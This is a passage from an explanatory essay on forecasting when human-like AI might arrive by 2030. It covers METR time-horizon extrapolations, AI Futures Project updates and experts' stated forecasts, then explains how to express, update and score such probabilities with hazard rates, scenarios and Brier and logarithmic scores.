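That 70 percent is the chance of a long horizon on METR's kind of software task. The forecaster still has to estimate the chance that an AI that gets that far can also do everything else in the chosen definition by the end of 2030. The final forecast is the product of the two, so it is 25 percent if the second chance is 36 percent, 56 percent if it is 80 percent, and 7 percent if it is 10 percent. The second chance can't be derived from METR's data, and it affects the forecast more than anything in the table.

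The result also depends heavily on the required success rate. Mythos Preview's horizon for an 80 percent success rate was only 3.1 hours, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. Changing only those three values lowers the result from 70 percent to 48 percent. Keeping the horizon for a 50 percent success rate but moving all the weight on the 129-day doubling time to 365 days gives 38 percent.

Errors in the starting point affect the arrival date less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a 129-day doubling time, that shifts the arrival date by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

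Forecasts can also confuse calendar years with working years. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* projects year-long tasks in 2031, based on a 12-hour starting horizon and an assumed doubling time of seven months. That date fits a year of 8,760 hours, which includes nights and weekends. METR measures working time, and with a 2,000-hour working year the same assumptions give mid-2030.

### What the extrapolation leaves out

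Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have results that a computer can check. METR expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work. It has also warned against reading much into horizons of months or years, because most human projects of that length require people to work together (METR, 2026), and none of its tasks did.

METR's newer tests give some idea of how far AI models fall short on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

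Data from inside AI companies also show shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The October rate suggests a horizon of about three hours. If the projection starts from three hours in October instead of METR's 17.4 hours in April, and keeps the 129-day doubling time, the horizon reaches a working year in early 2030 instead of September 2028. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

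Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data should replace the benchmark trend. He says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period for inferring a growth rate, but his objection to the starting level is good.

The same proportional increase in task length may be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that equal proportional increases are equally hard. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 turned out to be almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the fast growth in horizons in recent years may therefore have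 come from passing through a range where longer tasks were not much harder.

A shortage of computing power could also slow the trend. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander mentions a possible worldwide bottleneck around 2028. If the horizon doubled every 129 days until the end of that year and once a year afterwards, it would reach about 15,000 hours by the end of 2030, which is well over one working year but less than ten.

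AI could also speed up its own development, which would bring all the dates forward. This possibility accounts for much of the recent change in forecasts.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025. Its forecasting model simulates how better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI. The original version used METR's horizon to estimate when AI could replace human programmers, and later versions also used programmers' productivity and AI companies' revenue.

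The model's results depend heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this setting alone can move the date for an automated programmer from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 adjustable parameters instead of 33.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group made a much bigger change in November, after METR published a study of Anthropic.

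METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index and that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

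Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, write that even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Someone who gave such a slowdown a 20 percent chance, and thought it would rule out arrival before 2028, would reduce the second forecast to 28 to 52 percent.

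For part of the update, the group kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Filtering like this is a standard way to learn from new evidence, but here it discarded nearly all of the simulations, so the result depends on a few runs of a model that had just been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't determine why the model had gone wrong. Simpler extrapolations, which don't need this filtering, gave dates for the AI researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028, though they rely on much of the same evidence.

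That evidence has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the update goes in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

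### What prominent people have said

Google DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis give different forecasts for AGI, but they may barely disagree, because they define it differently. In November 2026 Legg gave a 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028, which requires only what a typical person can do. Hassabis has kept to a date of around 2030. At Davos in January 2026 he gave a 50 percent chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, and his definition includes the abilities of a great scientist.

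Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and talks about "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected such systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as requiring AI that can advance AI research with no human help, at least as fast as people do, and do nearly all the scientific work that a person could do remotely.

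The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the industry, uses the phrase "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody can say what would make that forecast wrong.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders are at the other extreme. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely* (2023), they required AI that could do almost all valuable human work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each if the earlier ones held:

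- Researchers find the necessary algorithms: 60 percent.
- AI can learn tasks quickly enough: 40 percent.
- Running it costs less than $25 an hour: 16 percent.
- Robots are good and cheap enough: 60 percent.
- Manufacturers can supply enough chips and electricity: 46 percent.
- Regulation, deliberate caution about AI, war, pandemics and depression don't get in the way: 70, 90, 70, 90 and 95 percent.

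The product is 0.4 percent by 2043, so their figure for 2030 would be lower still.

The strict definition explains only part of this result. Without the robot requirement and all five external obstacles, the estimate would still be only 1.8 percent. The 16 percent probability assigned to the cost condition matters more, and raising it to 80 percent would increase the 1.8 percent to 9 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may also have underestimated how much meeting the first few conditions would improve the odds of the rest. For instance, if AI had already learned to do nearly every job, it could help design cheaper chips.

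| Who | What would exist | Forecast | Stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg | AI that can do a typical person's cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", above Nobel level in most fields | By late 2026 or early 2027 | 2025 |
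| Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade | January 2026 |
| Alexander | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | June 2026 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI that can do almost all work for under $25 an hour | 0.4% by 2043 | 2023 |

### Why agreement may mean less than it seems

Many of these people benefit from being believed. METR carried out its study while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors will pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. But Amodei had also called for the industry to slow down, which suggests that raising money was not the only aim. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to pause AI development, and a date of 2027 makes that case more urgent. Sceptics may want to defend views they have held publicly for years.

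This is a reason to give more weight to forecasts whose reasoning others can check than to a date given without explanation by a chief executive, though it doesn't show that anyone is wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Journalists also choose whom to quote, and someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive in the 2040s, but isn't sure, makes a less interesting story than someone with a more extreme view. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, one sizeable minority gave HLMI at least an even chance within ten years and another gave it no chance. A reporter could quote only one of these groups and still quote everyone accurately.

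Shared evidence is harder to correct for. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes enthusiasts, people worried about AI safety and company bosses all citing the same METR chart in support of their views. Alexander cites the chart as evidence for his dates. He also co-wrote *AI 2027* and says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, siding with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Anyone who treats METR, the AI Futures Project and Alexander as three separate sources counts some of the same evidence three times.

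Alexander's June figures may also be out of date. By November, Lifland had moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of METR's study. If Alexander still defers to Lifland, his 50 percent date should now be earlier than 2034.

Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and that this is stronger evidence because the methods are independent. The methods are different, but the people using them have read the same papers and tried the same AI models. If the errors in ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only as accurate as the average of about 1.2 independent forecasts (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8)). The true correlation is unknown, but a flaw in METR's study of Anthropic would affect every forecast that relied on it.

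## How should such a forecast be expressed?

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster called Nadia puts the chance of human-like AI by the end of 2030 at 25 percent. As forecasters usually do, she also has opinions about later years, about what could speed up or slow down AI progress, and about how easily new evidence would change her mind. Readers need some of this to use her forecast, and most of it fits on half a page.

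### Several points on the curve

Nadia's forecast is less likely to mislead if she publishes both the 25 percent and her median year, 2036. The 25 percent alone wouldn't show whether her later dates were more like those of Ruth or Omar, the two invented forecasters from earlier. A reader who saw only Omar's median, 2070, would think he expected nothing for decades, even though he gave the same chance for 2030 as Ruth.

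Real forecasts have the same problem. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, made early that year, of when AI would match the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he left at least a 10 percent chance for dates after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential terms: 28 percent for the current one, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65 percent of the probability.

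Ord thinks most people would hear Kokotajlo's median, then four years away, as "three to five years", and would call him wrong once the year had passed. *AI 2027* may be judged the same way. One of its authors explained in the comments on Ord's essay that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By the time he moved it to 2028, the draft was nearly finished. Many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction anyway, and Ord expects its critics to describe it that way during 2027.

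A forecast should also include the chance that the event won't happen this century. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out that anyone who gives AGI some chance of never arriving has no average arrival date, because "never" isn't a year. A median still works if it counts those cases, but LEAP's median of 2050 left them out. Nadia gives a 15 percent chance of no human-like AI before 2100, and leaving that out would move her median from 2036 to about 2034.

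For surveys, Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the curve and the spread of opinion at each. For AI Impacts' 2023 data, he would give the years by which the median expert sees a 20 and an 80 percent chance that full automation is feasible, 2048 and 2103, along with the range of probabilities that the middle half of experts give for each year. For 2103, that range is 25 to 100 percent. Reporting both the years and the ranges separates the typical expert's uncertainty from disagreement among experts, which a single range would combine. He also offers a one-line version, that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, but it doesn't help readers interested in 2030 because it omits the 20 percent chance of an earlier date.

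Extra numbers put some readers off. One person replying to Ord guessed that three numbers would confuse more than 90 percent of people, while another pointed out that American students and their parents cope with ranges of college admission scores. For a general audience, Ord suggests saying, without percentages, that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That wording works well in conversation, but a published forecast can include three or four numbers.

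### What happens to 25 percent as the years pass

Nadia's figure covers four years, and it should fall if those years go by without human-like AI or any surprising news. How fast it falls depends on the hazard rate, or yearly chance of arrival. If that chance is the same every year and equals h, the chance of no arrival in four years is (1 − h)⁴. Setting this to 0.75 gives

h = 1 − 0.75^(1/4) = 0.069,

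or about 6.9 percent a year. The rate could also rise or fall over the four years and still produce 25 percent:

| | Constant rate | Rising rate | Falling rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance, 2027 to 2030 | 6.9% each year | 3%, 5.5%, 8%, 11% | 11%, 8%, 5.5%, 3% |
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 13% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance by the start of 2030 | 19% | 16% | 23% |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
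| Chance left for 2029 and 2030 if nothing has happened by the end of 2028 | 13% | 18% | 8% |

If the rate is constant, the forecast falls from 25 to 19 percent when "by 2030" means the start of the year rather than the end. If human-like AI hasn't arrived after two years, the probability that it arrives in the last two is about 13 percent. With the rising rate, that probability is 18 percent, because Nadia expected little to happen before 2029.

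One argument for a rising rate comes from a reader who commented on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that the earliest attempts at any particular invention had essentially no chance, and that success became almost inevitable once people understood the prerequisites. A shortage of computing power around 2028 would instead be a reason to expect a falling rate.

Nadia may also be unsure what the yearly chance is. Suppose she gives a 38 percent chance that AI is on a fast path, with a 20 percent chance of success each year, and a 62 percent chance that it is on a slow path, with a 1 percent chance each year. The overall chance of success by the end of 2030 is again 25 percent. If there is no success by the end of 2028, her probability for the fast path should fall to 29 percent, because two years without success are more likely on the slow path. The chance of success in the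 last two years is then about 12 percent. Davidson's calculation from the years without success follows the same logic.

If Nadia still says "25 percent by the end of 2030" in December 2028, her yearly chance has risen to 13.4 percent, almost twice what it was. The passing of time can't justify that increase unless she originally gave 2027 and 2028 no chance at all. Under the constant rate, her forecast should have fallen to 13 percent (odds of 0.155). To justify staying at 25 percent (odds of 0.333), she must have seen evidence about 2.2 times as likely if human-like AI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. AI systems running long research projects without help might qualify. If she can't name anything like that, she has probably just repeated her old forecast.

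(With a constant rate, she could honestly say "25 percent within the next four years" every December. This is one more reason to give a calendar date.)

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability it gave to AI fully automating AI research before 2028, because unusually fast progress in 2025 had seemed quite plausible and didn't happen. The probability for 2033 was harder to update, because 2025 had also strengthened the case for extrapolating a fast, steady trend. The author decided that the disappointments mattered more, but someone who weighed the evidence differently could have lowered the probability for 2028 and raised the one for 2033.

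### Conditions and scenarios

Some forecasters assume that there will be no war, no strict regulation and no fall in investment. Others try to allow for all of these. Nadia can do both by dividing the future into scenarios that don't overlap and that cover every possibility:

| Scenario, to the end of 2030 | Chance of the scenario | Chance of human-like AI in it | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
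| Investment continues, with no major war or strict limits on AI | 60% | 35% | 21 points |
| Investment falls sharply, with no major war or strict limits | 20% | 15% | 3 points |
| A major war or strict limits on AI | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| Total | 100% | | 25% |

If Nadia published the 35 percent estimate in one place and the 25 percent estimate in another, readers might think she had changed her mind. But she holds both, and the gap between them reflects how much she worries about wars, regulators and investors.

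The table also makes some updates easy. Suppose governments come close to an agreement on strict limits, and Nadia raises the probability of the last scenario to 50 percent and lowers the other two in proportion. Her total falls to 17.5 percent, though she has learned nothing new about the technology.

Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts to estimate how the predicted dates would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. They argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show whether any particular decision would change it.

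That is sensible advice, but a conditional probability doesn't measure cause and effect. Nadia gives only 15 percent if investment falls sharply, partly because less money would slow research and partly because investors would probably be leaving after disappointing results. A government that replaced the lost money would fix only the first problem, so it shouldn't expect to restore the chance to 35 percent.

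A forecast's conditions need to be defined as exactly as the event itself. "Continued investment" could mean that spending keeps growing or only that it doesn't collapse, and a forecaster who leaves this open can excuse almost any miss. Nadia might define a sharp fall in investment as the five biggest spenders on data centres spending less than half their 2026 total in any later year.

### Is "15 to 35 percent" better than "25 percent"?

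If Nadia says "15 to 35 percent" because she worries that 25 percent sounds too exact, readers won't know what the range means. It could be the spread of opinion among the experts she trusts, or the values between which she expects her own estimate to move. It could also mean that she has no exact credence.

People who defend imprecise probability think a range of probabilities is often the right response to weak evidence. If Nadia has no single fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if human-like AI arrives by 2030, a range describes her view accurately. But suppose somebody offers her the ticket for $20. A range that extends both above and below 20 percent doesn't settle whether she should buy it, whereas a credence of 25 percent does, because it makes the ticket worth $25 to her.

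*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard argument for expressing a forecast as a single number. If a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, its expected value is the midpoint. So if Nadia thinks every value from 15 to 35 percent is equally likely to be right, she should bet exactly as she would at 25 percent.

A single number doesn't show its resilience, or how well it would hold up against new evidence. The chance that two fair coins both land heads is 25 percent, and no amount of reading before the toss will change it. Nadia's 25 percent could be 40 percent by next summer. Both figures justify the same bet today, but only Nadia has a reason to do more research before betting. When judging resilience, a forecaster should count only changes that evidence would cause. *Disentangling some important forecasting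 concepts terms* excludes, for example, a 1 percent chance of a brain injury that leaves the forecaster believing something absurd.

Her expected changes also have to balance. If Nadia's forecast is 25 percent and she thinks new evidence will move it to either 15 or 45 percent, she must consider 15 twice as likely as 45, because 2/3 × 15 + 1/3 × 45 = 25. If she expects her forecast to rise on average, she should raise it now. The steady fall in an uneventful year also fits this rule. At a constant rate, human-like AI has a 6.9 percent chance of arriving in the first year, which would take the forecast to 100 percent. It has a 93.1 percent chance of not arriving, which would take the forecast to 19.4 percent and keeps the average at 25 percent.

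According to Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, current frameworks for assessing risk require anyone who gives a probability to also assess the strength of the knowledge behind it. Otherwise, people may dismiss a possible disaster because someone who knew little about it gave it a low probability.

Nadia should publish the single figure and explain the range in a separate sentence, such as "I think there is an 80 percent chance that my estimate will be between 10 and 40 percent a year from now."

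### Words and rounding

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success, but in writing they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". According to Friedman and colleagues, the general who wrote the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. A forecaster who gives human-like AI a 25 percent chance but writes only that it is "a real possibility" risks being misread in the same way.

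Experiments suggest that such misunderstandings are normal. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people turned 19 phrases into percentages. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British intelligence reports officially use for a 40 to 50 percent chance. Professionals can disagree just as much. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, including one who took it to mean 8 percent.

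"Plausible" is popular in writing about AI because it seems to commit the writer to very little. Derbyshire and colleagues tested how people understand it. They showed 264 people diagrams of what drives British house prices and Covid deaths, and asked each person for high and low future values that were either "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". With the simpler house-price diagram, the average gap between the high and low values was £66,000 for "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising". With a more complex diagram, the gaps for "probable" and "plausible" were almost the same, at £85,000 and £83,000. For Covid deaths, the difference between those two words was small enough to be due to chance. So a writer who calls AGI by 2030 "plausible", meaning only that nobody can rule it out, may leave some readers thinking it is probable.

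Official scales that assign a numerical range to each probability phrase help much more when the numbers appear beside the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. On average, readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 percent when the readers saw only words, and by 66 percent when the official range followed in brackets. A link to the scale, or a box that appeared on mouse-over, helped much less. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, also found that numbers, with or without words, worked better than words alone.

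One advantage of words is that they convey an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers do, as Collins and Mandel (2019) found in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. That can be a drawback when the writer didn't mean to recommend anything. "Unlikely" is a fair word for 25 percent, but it also suggests that the reader needn't worry.

Rounding Nadia's 25 percent to a coarser value could make it less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on 888,328 forecasts of world events that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal ranges, moved each forecast to the middle of its range, and measured how much the error grew. They measured error with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probability and the outcome.

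| Average increase in error | Seven ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters lost the most partly because their error was so small to begin with that even a slight increase was a large percentage of it. A few questions also raised their average loss. On the median question, using seven ranges increased their error by 10.2 percent. Other forecasters' error rose little with seven ranges.

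Rounding forecasts to two ranges, equivalent to "probably" and "probably not", turns every forecast below 50 percent into 25 percent. A published 25 percent could therefore be a careful estimate or another way of writing "probably not", and readers can't tell which without the forecaster's reasons.

These results may not apply to forecasts about 2030. People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and it is harder to make fine distinctions about events several years away. Even in that data, about three-quarters of forecasts were multiples of 5 percent. Nadia loses little by rounding her final answer to the nearest 5 percent, unless it is close to 0 or 100, because rounding 1 percent to 0 would treat an unlikely event as impossible.

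She should not round the intermediate figures. Rounding her yearly chance of 6.9 percent down to 5 percent would make her four-year total 18.5 percent, and rounding it up to 10 percent would make the total 34.4 percent.

### A model forecast

A headline can fit one sentence: "Nadia gives human-like AI a 25 percent chance by the end of 2030 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2036." The full version below uses LEAP's definition of AGI, along with the rising rate and the three scenarios from the tables above. It includes signs that would change her mind. One of these is AI doing more than half of AI research, which Sarma and colleagues suggest as a trigger for rethinking plans that assume a late date. All the probabilities are invented.

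> On 5 December 2026, Nadia gives a 25 percent chance that human-like AI will exist by midnight UTC at the end of 31 December 2030. By human-like AI she means a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. She gives 8 percent by the end of 2028, 50 percent by the end of 2036 and 75 percent by the end of 2060, with a 15 percent chance that no such system will exist before 2100. These figures allow for war, regulation and a fall in investment. Her chance for 2030 is 35 percent if investment continues with no major war or strict limits on AI, 15 percent if investment falls sharply, and 5 percent if there is a major war or governments impose strict limits. She gives these scenarios probabilities of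 60, 20 and 20 percent. She goes as high as 25 percent because the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to five months since 2023. She goes no higher because AI is still much weaker at work that needs judgement or long-term memory, and because the definition includes the office jobs that are hardest to automate. She expects progress to slow after 2030, when companies will find it harder to keep adding computing power. She would raise the 25 percent to about 40 if, by the end of 2027, independent testers found that AI could complete most software projects that take a skilled person a month, or that it was doing more than half of the research at a leading AI company. She would lower it to about 15 if the length of tasks that AI can complete stopped growing for a year. If 2027 brings no surprises, she will lower it to 23 because a year has passed. If human-like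 AI hasn't arrived by December 2027, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that her estimate for the end of 2030 will then be between 10 and 40 percent.

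## How can the forecast be checked, before and after 2030?

Neither outcome can prove a 25 percent forecast wrong, because when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 25 percent chance, a quarter of them happen. Readers can still grade the forecast with a scoring rule after the deadline, and they can begin some checks years earlier.

### Scoring rules

The best-known scoring rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system". They found it easier to work out which forecast would earn a good grade than to analyse the weather, so they sometimes forecast something they didn't believe. In its usual modern form, the Brier score for a yes-or-no event is

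(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. (Brier's original version gives exactly twice this number, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

The logarithmic score is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower is again better. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Here is how three forecasts of human-like AI by the end of 2030 would do, using natural logarithms:

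| Forecast | Brier, if it doesn't happen | Brier, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic, if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 0 percent to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score. The many AI researchers who told AI Impacts in 2023 that there was no chance of HLMI within ten years would have risked an infinite score.

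Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score only when they state what they believe. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. Suppose Nadia believes the probability is q but publishes p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If she believes the probability is 25 percent and reports that number, she expects a score of 0.1875.

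The plain gap between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. Nadia's expected penalty for publishing a forecast of p would be 0.25(1 − p) + 0.75p, or 0.25 + 0.5p, so she would minimize it by publishing 0 percent.

However, the Brier score penalizes exaggeration only slightly. If Nadia raised her forecast from 25 percent to 35, her expected score would worsen by 0.01. A forecaster might accept that loss to get a newspaper headline.

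Proper scoring rules can also rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening. On average, someone who says 0.1 percent will get a better Brier score than someone who says 2.5 percent, but a worse logarithmic score. So forecasters should agree on the rule before they know the result.

A forecast with several dates can be scored more than once. Nadia gave 8 percent by the end of 2028, so she will get her first score two years before the main deadline. Waghmare and Ziegel also describe a rule for scoring a whole curve, the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. It could give different scores to Ruth and Omar, who agree about 2030 but give 50 and 28 percent for 2033.

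### What one outcome can show

Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and the first puts the chance of human-like AI by the end of 2030 at 5 percent while the second puts it at 25 percent. If it hasn't arrived by then, the first had given that outcome a 95 percent chance and the second 75 percent. The evidence favours the first by 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.27 to 1. The reader's confidence that the first forecaster had the better view should rise only from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

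If human-like AI does arrive, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 0.25 ÷ 0.05, or 5 to 1, and the reader should be 83 percent confident in that person. This is much stronger evidence, but both forecasters thought this outcome unlikely.

The Brier scores can exaggerate the strength of the evidence. If nothing happens, one score (0.0625) is 25 times the other (0.0025), but the evidence favors the lower forecast by only 1.27 to 1. Logarithmic scores are better for this comparison because the gap between them is the logarithm of the evidence ratio.

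A real test of this kind is due in 2030, when the next questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament resolve, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One is whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probability was 1 percent and the AI experts' was 9 percent. If he has affirmed it, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or 1.09 to 1, which is close to no evidence.

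### How many forecasts it takes

A track record can reveal more than one outcome can. To test whether a forecaster's 25 percent really means 25 percent, one can collect many events to which they gave that figure and count how many happened. With n independent events, the standard error of the observed share is

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ n) = 0.433 ÷ √n.

Distinguishing a true rate of 25 percent from 15 percent at two standard errors takes 75 events, because 2 × 0.433 ÷ √75 = 0.10. About 19 of them should happen if the forecaster is calibrated, and about 11 if the true rate is 15 percent. In the second case, a test with 75 events will still miss the error about half the time. Catching it 80 percent of the time takes roughly 130 events.

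Deciding which of two people is the better forecaster takes even longer. The formula for the expected Brier score includes the term q(1 − q), where q is the true probability, and this term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that differences in score therefore show, in the long run, who is more accurate, even though nobody learns the true probabilities.

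But it takes many questions to show that one forecaster is better than another. If two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, their average scores over 100 questions need to differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation, according to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025). Its author won a tournament by 0.002. If one person always says 25 percent, another always says 15 percent, and 25 percent is right, the expected gap is just 0.01. It would take about 300 questions to show reliably that the first person is better.

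The winner of a large forecasting tournament may not be among the best forecasters, because with enough contestants, some of the less accurate ones will be lucky. In simulations in Aldous's *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), the winner of a 100-question contest was less likely than one would expect to be among the few best forecasters.

All these calculations assume independent questions, which AI questions are not. If a new training method works unusually well, AI may beat expectations in programming, mathematics and law all at once. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, analysed the same problem for elections, where polls that are wrong in one state tend to be wrong in others. If every pair of N results in the same election has a correlation of ρ, their formula implies that the N results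 are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Applied to AI, 75 questions with a correlation of 0.2 are worth fewer than five. Adding more questions barely helps, since the number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.2, or five. Getting the equivalent of 75 independent questions would take at least 15 separate periods of AI progress whose surprises had nothing to do with one another.

Human-like AI can arrive for the first time only once, so forecasters can't build a track record on it as they can on presidential elections, which come every four years. Even for elections, Grimmer and colleagues calculate that someone who calls 75 percent of them correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin.

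### Coherence

Some errors are visible before anything happens. The person in the earlier example who gave 25 percent by 2030 but 20 percent by 2040 would lose points as well as bets. If the person replaced both figures with 22.5 percent, their total Brier score for the two dates would improve in every possible case:

| Forecasts for 2030 and 2040 | AI arrives by 2030 | AI arrives from 2031 to 2040 | No AI by 2040 |
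| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% and 20% | 1.2025 | 0.7025 | 0.1025 |
| 22.5% and 22.5% | 1.2013 | 0.6513 | 0.1013 |

The same check works for related events. Nadia's definition requires AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, so her probability that AI will outperform top lawyers by the end of 2030 should be at least 25 percent. Somebody could ask her about lawyers a month later, without reminding her of the first figure. If she says 15 percent, she needs to change at least one of the two numbers.

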